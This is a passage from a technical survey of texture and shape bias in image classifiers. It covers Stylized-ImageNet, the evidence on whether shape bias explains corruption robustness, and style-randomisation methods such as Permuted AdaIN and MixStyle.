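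The system takes 0.027 seconds to repaint an image of 256 by 256 pixels, including the time to encode the painting, or about seven and a half hours for a million images. The quality is somewhat lower than the slow method's. Measured by style loss, the output roughly matched what the slow method reaches after 50 to 100 steps, whereas Huang and Belongie ran that method for 500 steps in their comparisons.

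### How Stylized-ImageNet is made

Geirhos and colleagues took their styles from Painter by Numbers, a collection of 79,434 paintings. For each photograph in ImageNet's training and validation sets, they drew a painting at random, cropped it to a square, scaled it to 224 by 224 pixels and used AdaIN with α = 1 to apply its style to the photograph. The photograph kept its label. They stylised each photograph once, so each painting supplied the style for more than a dozen photographs on average.

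The procedure picks each painting without regard to the photograph's label, so the painting's style gives no information about the class. It also works without group labels, which ImageNet lacks, because it doesn't require knowing each photograph's original texture.

If each photograph is repainted only once, the network trains on the same version of it in every epoch (one pass through the training set). *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) favours using a new style in every epoch. Random restyling during training can raise shape bias. In *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021), it produced the highest shape bias of all the augmentations tested, both for a ResNet-50 and for a small vision transformer.

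AdaIN was chosen partly because the slow method would have taken prohibitively long on all of ImageNet. It was also chosen so that the training and test images would come from different methods. The cue-conflict test images were made with the slow method, so a network could not score well on them merely by learning the peculiarities of AdaIN's output.

This separation is only partial, because both methods depend on the features of a VGG network and produce images that look painted. A network trained on SIN, unlike an ordinary one, has been trained on images like these. But Geirhos and colleagues also tested silhouettes filled with the texture of another class, which involve no style transfer, and the SIN-trained network still classified these by shape more often than the ordinary network did.

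### What small patches can still reveal

Repainting would be pointless if local patterns still gave the class away. Geirhos and colleagues checked this with BagNets, the networks that classify an image from small patches. The table gives top-5 accuracy, with the training set named before the test set:

| Network | ImageNet, ImageNet | ImageNet, SIN | SIN, SIN | SIN, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
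| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels reaches 70.0% accuracy on ImageNet but only 10.0% on SIN, even when trained on SIN. Repainting removes most of the fine texture that identified the class. The full ResNet-50 loses much less accuracy, so the repainted images still contain information about the class at larger scales.

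Geirhos and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that SIN forces a network to combine information across long distances, because a BagNet with 33-pixel patches still reaches 48.9% on it. Patches of that size can hold an ear or part of a wheel, so fragments of shape are also very useful on SIN, which removes local shape less thoroughly than fine texture.

The last column may also overstate how well features learned from SIN transfer to photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on SIN reached 82.6% on ordinary photographs without any fine-tuning, while one trained on photographs reached only 16.4% on SIN. This suggests that shape-based features transfer to photographs much better than texture-based features transfer to repainted images. But Geirhos and colleagues started all their SIN training from weights already trained on ImageNet, because this gave better results, so some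 of the 82.6% may come from that earlier training on photographs.

### Accuracy and object detection

On the cue-conflict test, training on SIN raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 22% to 81%. It also raised the shape bias of AlexNet and VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues then compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with three versions: one trained on SIN alone, one trained jointly on SIN and ImageNet, and one trained jointly and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

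| Training | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Detection score on Pascal VOC | Corruption error on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| SIN alone | 60.18% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| SIN and ImageNet | 74.59% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| SIN and ImageNet, then fine-tuned | 76.72% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Training on Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) alone lowers top-1 accuracy, which counts only the highest-ranked guess, by 16 percentage points. A network that has learned to ignore texture can be expected to lose some accuracy.

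Joint training followed by fine-tuning beats ordinary training by 0.6 points, but this is weak evidence that SIN improves accuracy, because the fine-tuned network also trained for longer. After its initial ImageNet training, it went through 45 epochs on the combined data and 60 more on ImageNet, while the ordinary network was a standard pretrained model. Geirhos and colleagues report no network given the same amount of extra training on photographs alone. Brochu (2019), in *Increasing Shape Bias in ImageNet-Trained Networks Using Transfer Learning and Domain-Adversarial Methods*, repeated the method on four image classification datasets and found more shape bias and robustness but no gain in accuracy.

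The improvement in object detection is larger. In the Pascal VOC photographs, a detector has to draw a box around each object and name it. Detectors are scored out of 100, and a box counts only if it overlaps the correct one sufficiently. Geirhos and colleagues built the same detector on each network, and the score rose from 70.7 with ordinary training to 75.1 with joint training and fine-tuning. They suggest that a shape-based representation suits the task because the boxes follow the outlines of objects.

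Their table makes it doubtful that shape bias explains the joint networks' better results. The network trained on SIN alone had a shape bias of 81% but scored 70.6, no better than the ordinary one. Its weaker performance on photographs may have cancelled out a benefit from shape. The joint networks may also have done better because they had learned from more varied images.

### Shape bias after joint training and fine-tuning

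The figure of 81% belongs to the network trained on SIN alone, which is the least accurate of the three on photographs. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, retested all three as part of a study of 48 ResNet-50 networks. They measured top-1 accuracy on stylised images from 16 classes, on corrupted photographs, on renditions such as cartoons, paintings and toys, and on sketches:

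| Training | Stylised images | Corrupted photographs | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.1% | 41.1% | 36.2% | 24.1% |
| SIN alone | 90.9% | 39.8% | 40.2% | 30.1% |
| SIN and ImageNet | 91.0% | 46.9% | 41.6% | 29.7% |
| SIN and ImageNet, then fine-tuned | 45.0% | 43.6% | 38.9% | 26.9% |

The jointly trained network recognised stylised images as well as the network trained only on them. Fine-tuning it on photographs then reduced its advantage over the ordinary network on stylised images from 53.9 points to 7.9, so only about 15% of the gain remained.

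However, shape bias measures which cue a network prefers when shape and texture conflict, so a jointly trained network could recognise repainted objects by their shape and still favour texture in those conflicts. Gavrikov and Keuper found that ImageNet accuracy fell steadily as shape bias rose across their 48 networks, without significant outliers. If the SIN networks follow this trend, the jointly trained one should have a shape bias well below 81%, and the fine-tuned one should be close to the ordinary network, which scored 21% in Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements.

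Geirhos and colleagues named the fine-tuned network Shape-ResNet, and its results make SIN look like an improvement with no drawback. The name is probably misleading. High shape bias came with a large loss of accuracy, and Shape-ResNet, which avoided that loss, appears to have kept little of its shape bias.

Fine-tuning undid some effects more than others. About 40% of the gain on corrupted photographs remained, as did about half the gain on renditions and sketches. This is an early sign that robustness and shape bias can vary independently. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) argue that the variety of styles explains the gain in robustness.

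### Noise, weather and blur

Geirhos and colleagues report the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C. This measure divides a network's error on each of 15 corruptions by AlexNet's error on the same images, then averages the ratios and multiplies by 100. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower scores are better.

Joint training lowered the mean corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3, although none of the corruptions were part of the training. SIN alone raised it slightly, to 77.3. The average conceals large differences between corruptions:

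| Corruption | Ordinary | SIN alone | SIN and ImageNet | Then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 79.8 | 71.2 | 66.2 | 75.9 |
| Snow | 77.8 | 71.8 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
| Low or altered contrast | 71.4 | 63.6 | 66.4 | 67.6 |
| Defocus blur | 74.7 | 88.8 | 69.6 | 71.7 |
| Zoom blur | 79.9 | 90.9 | 80.5 | 79.7 |
| Brightness | 56.6 | 79.0 | 57.8 | 55.7 |
| JPEG compression | 76.8 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 73.2 |

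The network trained on SIN alone handled noise and snow better than the ordinary network, but was much worse on defocus blur, zoom blur, brightness and JPEG compression, partly because it was less accurate on clean photographs to begin with. By Gavrikov and Keuper's figures, it kept 66% of its clean accuracy on corrupted photographs, while the ordinary network kept 54%. Joint training improved results on 13 of the 15 corruptions and made them slightly worse on the other two, zoom blur and brightness.

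In a separate set of tests, Geirhos and colleagues distorted images by degrees and compared the networks with people. The network trained on SIN alone did better than the ordinary one under noise, reduced contrast and several other distortions, and came close to human performance. Blurring also stood out here, as the only distortion that harmed this network more than the ordinary one. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain an unusual amount of fine, sharp structure, and that the network came to rely on sharp edges, which blurring removes.

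Gavrikov and Keuper's results fit this explanation. They filtered out all but the coarsest structure of ImageNet photographs, at several strengths, and measured how much of its accuracy each network kept. The ordinary network kept 63% on average and the SIN-trained network 56%. Sharp outlines are fine detail, so a network can prefer shape, as the SIN-trained one does, without relying on coarse structure.

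### Where repainting fails

Style transfer does not cleanly separate an object's texture from the rest of the picture. Gatys and colleagues acknowledge that content and style cannot be fully separated, and that usually no image perfectly matches both the content of one picture and the style of another. If the style dominates, hardly any of the photograph's content remains.

The encoder causes some of the loss of detail. VGG-19 halves the resolution three times before the layer where AdaIN operates, so an image 224 pixels wide becomes a 28 by 28 grid. Each position has 512 channels, which can describe some of the detail around it, but the decoder has to reconstruct the rest. When α is 1, the decoder works from features whose statistics fully match the painting's. Small details, such as the markings that distinguish two similar breeds, are therefore likely to disappear along with the texture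 that the method is meant to remove.

Style transfer also changes colour. In *Controlling Perceptual Factors in Neural Style Transfer* (Gatys, Ecker and colleagues, 2016), a photograph of a farmhouse takes on the colours of the van Gogh painting that supplied its style. The paper describes two ways to prevent this. One transfers style only in the brightness of the image and keeps the photograph's colours. The other first adjusts the painting's colours to match the photograph. Huang and Belongie show that the second also works with AdaIN, but the published recipe for SIN includes neither. Training on SIN therefore makes both colour and texture uninformative, so its effects can't be attributed to the loss of texture alone. It would be a poor choice for images of stained tissue, where colour helps with diagnosis.

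Both the slow method and AdaIN apply the painting's statistics to the whole picture, including the background. The slow method can therefore put textures from the ground of a painting into the sky of a photograph. AdaIN uses one mean and one standard deviation per channel for the entire image, unless someone supplies a mask that separates the regions. After stylisation, an object that stood out from its surroundings mainly by its surface may blend into them. Blurred boundaries are an even greater problem in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) stresses that the image and its label mask must remain precisely aligned for this task.

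Each repainted image keeps its original label, and no step checks whether the object is still recognisable. This is especially risky for classes that people identify by their surface, such as stone walls and guacamole. A repainted image of one may contain almost nothing that justifies its label, and training on it then amounts to training on a wrong label. A ResNet-50 trained on SIN still leaves the correct class out of its top five guesses for 21% of SIN's validation images, compared with 7% for an ordinary network on the original photographs. The object is probably unrecognisable in some of the SIN images that the first network gets wrong, but accuracy alone cannot separate these from images that are merely harder.

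## Whether shape bias explains the gain in robustness

Joint training on SIN and photographs makes a network more robust to most corruptions. Geirhos and colleagues attributed this to shape bias. They argued that corruptions such as noise disturb texture more than outlines, so a network that relies on outlines should lose less accuracy. Mummadi and colleagues tested a rival explanation, in which style transfer acts as a strong form of data augmentation. Training on objects with widely varied appearances would then make the network's features robust whether or not they describe shape, and shape bias would be a by-product.

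Experiments with SIN alone can't show whether shape bias or variety causes the gain in robustness, because repainting the images increases both. But the two explanations imply different results with other training sets. If shape bias is the cause, other ways of raising it should also raise robustness, and putting natural texture back into the images should lower robustness. If variety is the cause, robustness should depend on whether the training images vary in style.

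Some researchers still design methods on the assumption that shape bias makes classifiers more robust. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025) added two terms to the training loss, each intended to encourage the use of shape. Mean accuracy on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs, rose from 68.3% to 68.6% with one term and 69.1% with the other. They did not measure shape bias. The more successful term also raised accuracy more on clean images (1.4 points) than on corrupted ones (0.8 points), so the result is little evidence that shape bias explains the gain in robustness.

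### Edges with and without style

Mummadi and colleagues took 20 ImageNet classes, with about 25,800 training photographs, and made several versions of the training set. An edge detector reduced each photograph to a black-and-white edge map, which keeps contours and removes texture. Style transfer then gave the edge maps the styles of paintings. For a further version, they blended each stylised edge map with the original photograph:

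blend = (1 − α) · stylised edge map + α · photograph

with α = 0.5, which restores much of the natural texture.

They trained a ResNet-18 on each version for 75 epochs, then for another 75 on that version together with ordinary photographs. They also trained one network on edge maps first and then on SIN and photographs, and a comparison network on photographs only. All reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs, so differences in basic ability do not explain the results.

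The shape and texture columns below give the number of shape and texture answers on 100 cue-conflict images. Shape bias, calculated here from those counts, is the usual ratio of shape answers to shape and texture answers combined. Mean corruption accuracy is the average over 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at five strengths.

| Training images | Shape | Texture | Shape bias | Mean corruption accuracy |
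|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.69% |
| SIN | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.64% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.01% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.81% |
| Edge maps, then SIN | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.55% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 78.96% |

Training on edge maps raised the number of shape decisions from 11 to 46, but corruption accuracy fell by almost 3 points. Adding style to the edge maps raised corruption accuracy by about 10 points. Blending the photographs back in then cut shape decisions from 55 to 22 but raised corruption accuracy by another 7 points, to the highest value in the table. Every network trained with style transfer was more robust than both networks trained without it. The variety explanation predicts this pattern, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that shape bias produces the robustness.

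Mummadi and colleagues describe the edge-trained network as more shape-biased than the SIN network because it made more shape decisions. The usual ratio reverses the order, since the SIN network almost never chose the texture. The edge-trained network's lead in shape decisions also depended largely on an extra step that randomises style inside the network. Without this step, it made 155 shape decisions on a larger set of 400 hybrids, and the SIN network made 144. The main conclusion holds by either measure. By the ratio, the edge-trained network is still far more shape-biased than the ordinary one but no more robust, and the most robust network has only a moderate shape bias.

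The second stage of training also weighted the images unequally. SIN images had full weight in the loss, but edge maps, plain or stylised, had only a hundredth of the weight of photographs, because a larger weight reduced accuracy on clean images. This difference may explain part of the gap between the stylised edge maps and SIN. It does not make shape bias a better explanation for robustness, though, because the edge-trained network kept its high shape bias despite the small weight and still gained no robustness.

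Mummadi and colleagues found the same pattern in a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121, a MobileNetV2 and a ResNet-18 with a different kind of normalisation. Edge maps never raised corruption accuracy above that of ordinary training. In the ResNet-50 they lowered it from 58.0% to 52.2%, while SIN raised it to 78.2%. The blended images roughly matched SIN in most of these networks but did not beat it, so their small lead in the table is probably not a general advantage. They still came close to SIN's robustness in each network, with fewer shape decisions. On 200 ImageNet classes, starting with edge maps before SIN raised shape decisions from 273 to 337 out of 880 and lowered corruption accuracy from 52.4% to 47.7%.

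Accuracy on corrupted images dropped when either part dominated the blend, with α close to 0 (almost pure stylised edges) or close to 1 (almost pure photographs). Mummadi and colleagues suggest that augmentation helps most when it varies the appearance of images strongly but keeps them close to natural ones.

When Mummadi and colleagues took the styles from other photographs in the same 20 classes instead of from paintings, the gain in robustness was nearly as large. The peculiarities of paintings, such as brushstrokes, are therefore not essential. The result doesn't establish whether shape or variety explains the gain, because a style borrowed from a random photograph also makes texture uninformative.

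### Features that an ordinary network already has

Mummadi and colleagues also asked whether an ordinary network lacks robust features or merely makes little use of them. They used its normalisation layers, which standardise the feature maps and then apply a scale γ and a shift β to each channel i:

output_i = γ_i · normalised_i + β_i

This has the same form as AdaIN, except that the network learns γ and β during training instead of taking them from a painting. Mummadi and colleagues kept all the filters of a photograph-trained network fixed and tuned only γ and β on images with one type of corruption. They then tested the network on the same type:

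| Corruption | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 43.0% | 77.3% |
| Frost | 66.6% | 81.0% |
| Pixelation | 78.5% | 87.0% |

Tuning the same parameters on SIN in a separate run raised accuracy on stylised images from 42% to 68%. Shape decisions rose from 63 to 130 out of 400, and texture decisions fell from 39 to 13 out of 100.

The filters did not change, so the photograph-trained network must already have had most of what it needed to recognise shapes and corrupted objects. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that it had learned shape-based and robust features but gave them little weight. The Waterbirds networks described earlier had also learned to recognise the birds, but the background overrode those features in their predictions. Describing the tuning as reweighting is a slight simplification, because changing γ and β in an early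 layer also changes the input to every later filter and so can create new combinations of features.

The gains in shape bias and in robustness came from different tuning runs with different target images, so they do not show that the two go together. Each network was also tuned on the corruption it was later tested on, so the tuning is not a practical remedy for unknown corruptions.

### Correlations across many networks

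A few training sets can provide counterexamples to the shape account, but they can't show how shape bias and robustness are related in general. Gavrikov and Keuper looked for a general relationship in their 48 ResNet-50 networks. Because the networks all had the same architecture, differences in architecture couldn't create a correlation by affecting both shape bias and robustness. The training methods included ordinary training, augmentation, SIN, adversarial training, contrastive learning (which teaches a network to give similar features to different views of one image) and modern recipes.

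They measured four kinds of generalisation:

- accuracy on ImageNet's validation set, a relabelled version of it and a newer test set
- accuracy on two collections of corruptions and on photographs selected for being hard to classify
- accuracy on changed depictions of objects, namely renditions, sketches and SIN images
- accuracy under adversarial attack

For each kind they computed Spearman's rank correlation with shape bias. If d is the difference between a network's rank in shape bias and its rank in accuracy, and there are no ties, then

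r = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

for n networks. The value is 1 if the rankings agree and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It can be close to 0 even when there is a strong relationship, if accuracy first rises and then falls, so Gavrikov and Keuper also inspected the plots.

Besides the fall in ordinary ImageNet accuracy mentioned earlier, they found that among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy on the other kinds of generalisation first rose and then fell as shape bias increased. The best of them on changed depictions and adversarial attacks had a shape bias of about 0.5. Among the remaining networks, shape bias correlated only with accuracy on changed depictions, and only moderately. It did not predict robustness to corruptions.

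Even the correlation between shape bias and robustness to changed depictions may partly reflect how shape bias is measured. One of the three test sets in that group, SIN, resembles the cue-conflict images used for the shape bias score. Still, shape plausibly helps with sketches and cartoons.

Gavrikov and Keuper also tested a ResNet-50 trained on about 100 million additional images. It generally performed better than the ordinary network but had the same shape bias, 0.21, so better generalisation does not require a higher shape bias. They caution that their data can neither prove nor rule out a causal effect, and that their adversarially trained networks all came from nearly identical recipes.

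In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) trained 39 ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each with a different augmentation and no other differences. They tested them on 17 sets of altered images. Five of the sets change the style, for example by turning photographs into sketches or silhouettes, and the other twelve degrade the image, mostly with noise, blur or similar effects. Networks with higher shape bias usually did better on the style sets and worse on the degraded ones.

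However, the trend is weak evidence about causes, because each augmentation changes much more than shape bias. The five style sets also include the cue-conflict images, which favour shape-biased networks by design.

Golpayegani and colleagues also criticise the edge-map experiment because edge maps omit useful information about shape, for instance when something partly hides the object. This objection is fair, since the omission limits what the edge-trained network could learn. They are mistaken, however, in objecting that Mummadi and colleagues tested only a few corruptions, because the averages cover 15 types.

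### When texture survives better than shape

The claim that shape bias explains the gain in robustness assumes that corruptions leave shape intact. This is plausible for noise, but blur softens contours and elastic distortion bends them. Qiu, Kan and colleagues tested the assumption in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, using 64 classes of animals and 64 classes of artefacts. They trained one ResNet-50 to favour shape by replacing half of its training images with edge drawings or maps that suppress repeated patterns, and another to favour texture by replacing half with shuffled patches.

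They then repeated the comparison with AugMix, an augmentation method that applies random sequences of simple edits. One network trained only with edits to colour and brightness, which leave shape intact, and the other only with edits that shift, shear or rotate the image. The table gives accuracy on corrupted images:

| Corruption | Edge images | Shuffled patches | AugMix, colour edits | AugMix, spatial edits |
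|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 types | 45.6% | 41.3% | 58.1% | 55.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 32.1% | 23.4% | 52.7% | 43.0% |
| Snow | 39.5% | 28.3% | 47.6% | 45.5% |
| Pixelation | 55.7% | 47.2% | 65.5% | 57.4% |
| Defocus blur | 42.4% | 42.7% | 46.4% | 57.1% |
| Motion blur | 45.1% | 46.1% | 50.9% | 66.9% |
| Zoom blur | 44.2% | 50.8% | 50.9% | 64.9% |
| Elastic distortion | 56.6% | 60.5% | 64.4% | 69.6% |

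The networks trained to favour shape did better on average, but those trained to favour texture did better on every type of blur and on elastic distortion. The average depends on the mix of corruptions in ImageNet-C, so the texture-trained networks could have had the higher average on a benchmark with more blur and less noise.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the pattern to which cue each corruption damages, but they also note that blurred and distorted images may resemble the texture-trained network's training images more closely. This alternative is especially plausible for AugMix, because it averages several edited copies of an image, and averaging shifted copies produces something like motion blur. The experiment is good evidence that no single preference suits every corruption, but it doesn't separate the effect of the preference from that of the augmentation that produced it.

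Which cue is more useful also depends on the object. Qiu and colleagues trained networks on shape images alone or texture images alone, then tested them on corrupted images. For animals, accuracy was 25% with shape and 28% with texture. For artefacts, it was 34% with shape and 19% with texture. They suggest that an artefact's shape is closely tied to its function, while animals with similar outlines can belong to different classes.

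### A stronger case for shape

Defenders of the shape account can reply that these studies never properly measured shape. The cue-conflict score has the flaws described earlier, and a network can score well on it by using local contours. The edge-map experiment would then show only that sensitivity to edges does not make a network robust. It would not test whether recognising the overall arrangement of an object's parts does.

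The choice of measure can reverse a correlation. Across 32 ResNet-50 networks, Kim and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy rose with a preference for texture when they used the cue-conflict score, but with a preference for shape when they used their own images and measure. This weakens any conclusion from the negative correlation that Gavrikov and Keuper found between shape bias and ordinary accuracy. It doesn't show that shape bias improves robustness, because Kim and colleagues compared their measure with accuracy on ordinary images, not corrupted ones.

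The best positive evidence comes from *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025). They modified training images to imitate how human vision develops from birth to age 25. Early in training, the images are blurred and almost colourless, and their weakest spatial frequencies are removed to imitate an infant's low sensitivity to contrast. All three limitations gradually relax during training.

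On a collection of 1.5 million images, one version of this training raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.34 to 0.70 and its accuracy on clean images from 63.0% to 65.0%. Other versions reached a shape bias of up to 0.90. Lu and colleagues tested an intermediate version on 16 types of degradation. When the degradation was strong, the network trained this way was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate when image quality was poor.

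Shape bias and robustness also rose together when Lu and colleagues applied the limitations separately, as expected if shape bias explains the gain in robustness. Reduced contrast sensitivity alone gave a shape bias of 0.73 and accounted for most of the gain. Blur alone gave a shape bias of only 0.41 and helped mainly on blurred and compressed images.

A common cause could also explain both the shape bias and the gain in robustness. The contrast step deletes weak frequency components from the training images, so the network may learn to ignore such components. That would help against noise whether or not the network recognised shapes. Because the developmental training adds no noise, the noise results do at least rule out the simplest objection, that the network had practised on the test corruptions.

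Lu and colleagues then tested shape recognition without style transfer, using 6,874 scenes whose elements are arranged into one of 16 shapes, such as a forest in the outline of a cat. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the shape in 8.7% of the scenes, one trained on style-transferred images in 14.3%, and the most shape-biased developmental network in 36.2%. A high cue-conflict score evidently does not guarantee that a network recognises global shape.

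This supports the complaint about the score, but it undermines the original explanation of SIN, because if training on stylised images only slightly improves recognition of global shape, global shape is unlikely to explain the large gain in corruption robustness. Lu and colleagues' results still make it more plausible that some kind of shape processing aids robustness.

*The Shape of Events*, a more recent comparison, again separates shape recognition from resistance to noise. Its main method uses an event camera, which records changes in brightness and therefore responds mainly to edges. The researchers trained a teacher network on event-camera recordings of ImageNet, then trained a ResNet-34 on ordinary photographs while also training it to match the teacher's predictions. For comparison, they used one teacher trained on edge drawings and another trained on the differences between two altered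 views of the same photograph. They also trained networks on adversarial images, on noisy images, and on SIN together with photographs.

The table gives accuracy on clean photographs and on sketches, and the number of points each network lost when noise affected only the finest detail:

| Training | Clean photographs | Sketches | Loss under fine noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 23.7% | 29.6 |
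| Event-camera teacher | 69.7% | 28.1% | 12.2 |
| Edge-drawing teacher | 71.1% | 27.9% | 35.5 |
| Difference-image teacher | 71.8% | 20.5% | 10.7 |
| Adversarial images | 66.0% | 21.3% | 1.5 |
| Noisy images | 74.4% | 25.4% | 16.2 |
| SIN and photographs | 72.2% | 30.8% | 10.3 |

The edge-drawing teacher improved recognition of sketches but increased the loss under noise, which matches what Mummadi and colleagues found with edge maps. Adversarial training and the difference-image teacher greatly reduced the loss under noise but made sketches harder to recognise. SIN improved performance on both sketches and noise. Sketch accuracy is only a rough measure of shape recognition, and fine noise is only one corruption, but these results show that either ability can improve while the other gets worse.

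## Changing style inside the network, and simpler augmentations

Making Stylized-ImageNet requires an encoder and a decoder as well as AdaIN. A classifier already computes feature maps, so several groups apply AdaIN between its layers during training, without producing images. Others change the photographs, but with much simpler operations than style transfer, such as distorting colours or adding noise. If stylised training helps because it varies appearance, as Mummadi and colleagues argue, these simpler methods should bring some of the same benefits.

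### Replacing statistics between layers

The methods that work inside the network share one formula. If x holds the values of one channel for one training image, with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), the layer passes on

output = γ · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + β

in place of x. The image keeps its label. AdaIN takes γ and β from a painting, and the newer methods differ mainly in where they get these two numbers.

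Nuriel, Benaim and Wolf (2020), in *Permuted AdaIN*, take them from another image in the same batch, the set of images that a network processes together in one training step. They draw a random permutation π of the batch and give image i the statistics of image π(i):

γ = σ(x_π(i)), β = μ(x_π(i))

Each convolutional layer does this independently with a probability of only 0.01. In a network with 50 such layers, about 40% of training steps then include at least one swap. (The formula printed in the paper has the two probabilities the wrong way round.)

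Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, mix the statistics of two images x and x′ instead of swapping them:

γ = λ · σ(x) + (1 − λ) · σ(x′)

β = λ · μ(x) + (1 − λ) · μ(x′)

MixStyle draws λ from a Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution, which mostly gives values near 0 or 1, so one image's style usually dominates. It mixes styles in half of the training steps. The mixing is algebraically the same as AdaIN's strength setting with α = 1 − λ, so MixStyle stylises the features at a random strength, using other training images instead of paintings as the source of style.

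Both methods assume that the training images already vary enough in style. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Feature-based Style Randomization for Domain Generalization*, object that MixStyle only combines styles from the few sources in the training set. Their alternative feeds an image's statistics, together with random noise, through a small trained network that outputs new ones. A simpler option, from *Uncertainty Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), is to draw the new statistics at random around the image's own:

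γ ~ N(σ(x), Σ_σ²), β ~ N(μ(x), Σ_μ²)

Here Σ_σ and Σ_μ determine how much the style can change. A follow-up, *Modeling Uncertain Feature Representation for Domain Generalization* (2023), also adjusts the statistics at test time to compensate for an unfamiliar style.

Random statistics have to stay plausible. When Nuriel and colleagues replaced the borrowed statistics with draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a ResNet-18 reached only 57.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The same network reached 76.1% with ordinary training and 77.8% with statistics borrowed from other images. Random draws were used as rarely as borrowed statistics, so even occasional exposure to unnatural values can greatly reduce accuracy.

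### A branch trained against style

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Domain Gap by Reducing Style Bias*, go further with what they call style-agnostic networks. They split a CNN into a feature extractor, made of the early stages, and a classifier, made of the rest. Between the two they mix the statistics of random pairs of images, as in MixStyle but with a weight drawn evenly between 0 and 1. During training they also attach a second classifier, whose job is to predict the label from style alone. For an image with features z and a random other image with features z′, its input is

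σ(z) · (z′ − μ(z′)) / σ(z′) + μ(z)

This has the layout of the other image and the statistics of the first. Training then alternates between three steps:

1. The extractor and the main classifier learn to predict the label from features with randomised style.
2. The style classifier learns to predict the label of the image that supplied the style.
3. The extractor learns to make the style classifier fail, by minimising −λ_adv · Σ_k (1/K) · log p_k, where p_k is the probability that the style classifier gives to class k and K is the number of classes.

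The loss in the third step is lowest when the style classifier gives every class the same probability, which means it can no longer predict the label from the statistics. Nam and colleagues discard the style classifier after training, so the finished network is no larger or slower than an ordinary one.

They tested the method on PACS, a collection of 9,991 images of seven classes in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. A network trains on three domains and is tested on the fourth. A ResNet-18 averaged 79.3% accuracy over the four tests with ordinary training, 82.4% with style randomisation alone, 81.2% with the adversarial branch alone and 83.3% with both. In a separate experiment on ImageNet classes, shape bias kept rising as λ_adv increased, but accuracy on PACS peaked when λ_adv was about 0.1. Nam and colleagues suggest that a stronger adversary makes training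 harder.

### When the statistics carry the class

All these methods assume that a channel's mean and standard deviation describe style and that the class lies in the spatial pattern. This holds fairly well in early layers and breaks down near the output. Zhou and colleagues inserted MixStyle after different blocks of a ResNet, which has four, and measured accuracy on PACS. They also measured how well a network trained to match pictures of the same person on one set of cameras did so on another set, scored out of 100:

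| Blocks followed by MixStyle | PACS | Matching people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 19.3 |
| 1 | 80.1% | 22.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 81.6% | 23.8 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 82.8% | 22.0 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 75.6% | 10.2 |

After the fourth block, the network averages each channel over all positions and passes only these averages to the linear classifier, so mixing them with another image's averages while keeping the original label teaches the network a partly wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues plotted the channel statistics and found that they clustered by domain after the first three blocks but by class after the fourth.

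Permuted AdaIN seems to contradict this, because on CIFAR-100 it helped most when applied in the last two blocks. But it swaps statistics in 1% of cases, while MixStyle mixes them in 50%, so changing the statistics in late layers may be harmful only when done often. Nuriel and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet fell sharply once the probability of a swap exceeded 10%.

Choosing an early layer does not help if style is a core feature. In satellite images or stained tissue, colour and texture help define the class and affect the statistics from the first layer on. The adversarial branch is the riskiest choice for such images because it trains the extractor to remove any class information in the statistics, whether or not that information would still be valid on new images.

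### Global statistics and texture

Changing channel statistics also alters texture less than its link with style transfer suggests. Nuriel and colleagues replaced one image's statistics with another's inside a network that reconstructs its input. The reconstruction took on the second image's colours and general appearance but kept the first image's fine detail, whereas the slow style-transfer method replaced the detail too. They therefore describe permuted AdaIN as a remedy for reliance on global properties such as brightness, contrast and overall colour.

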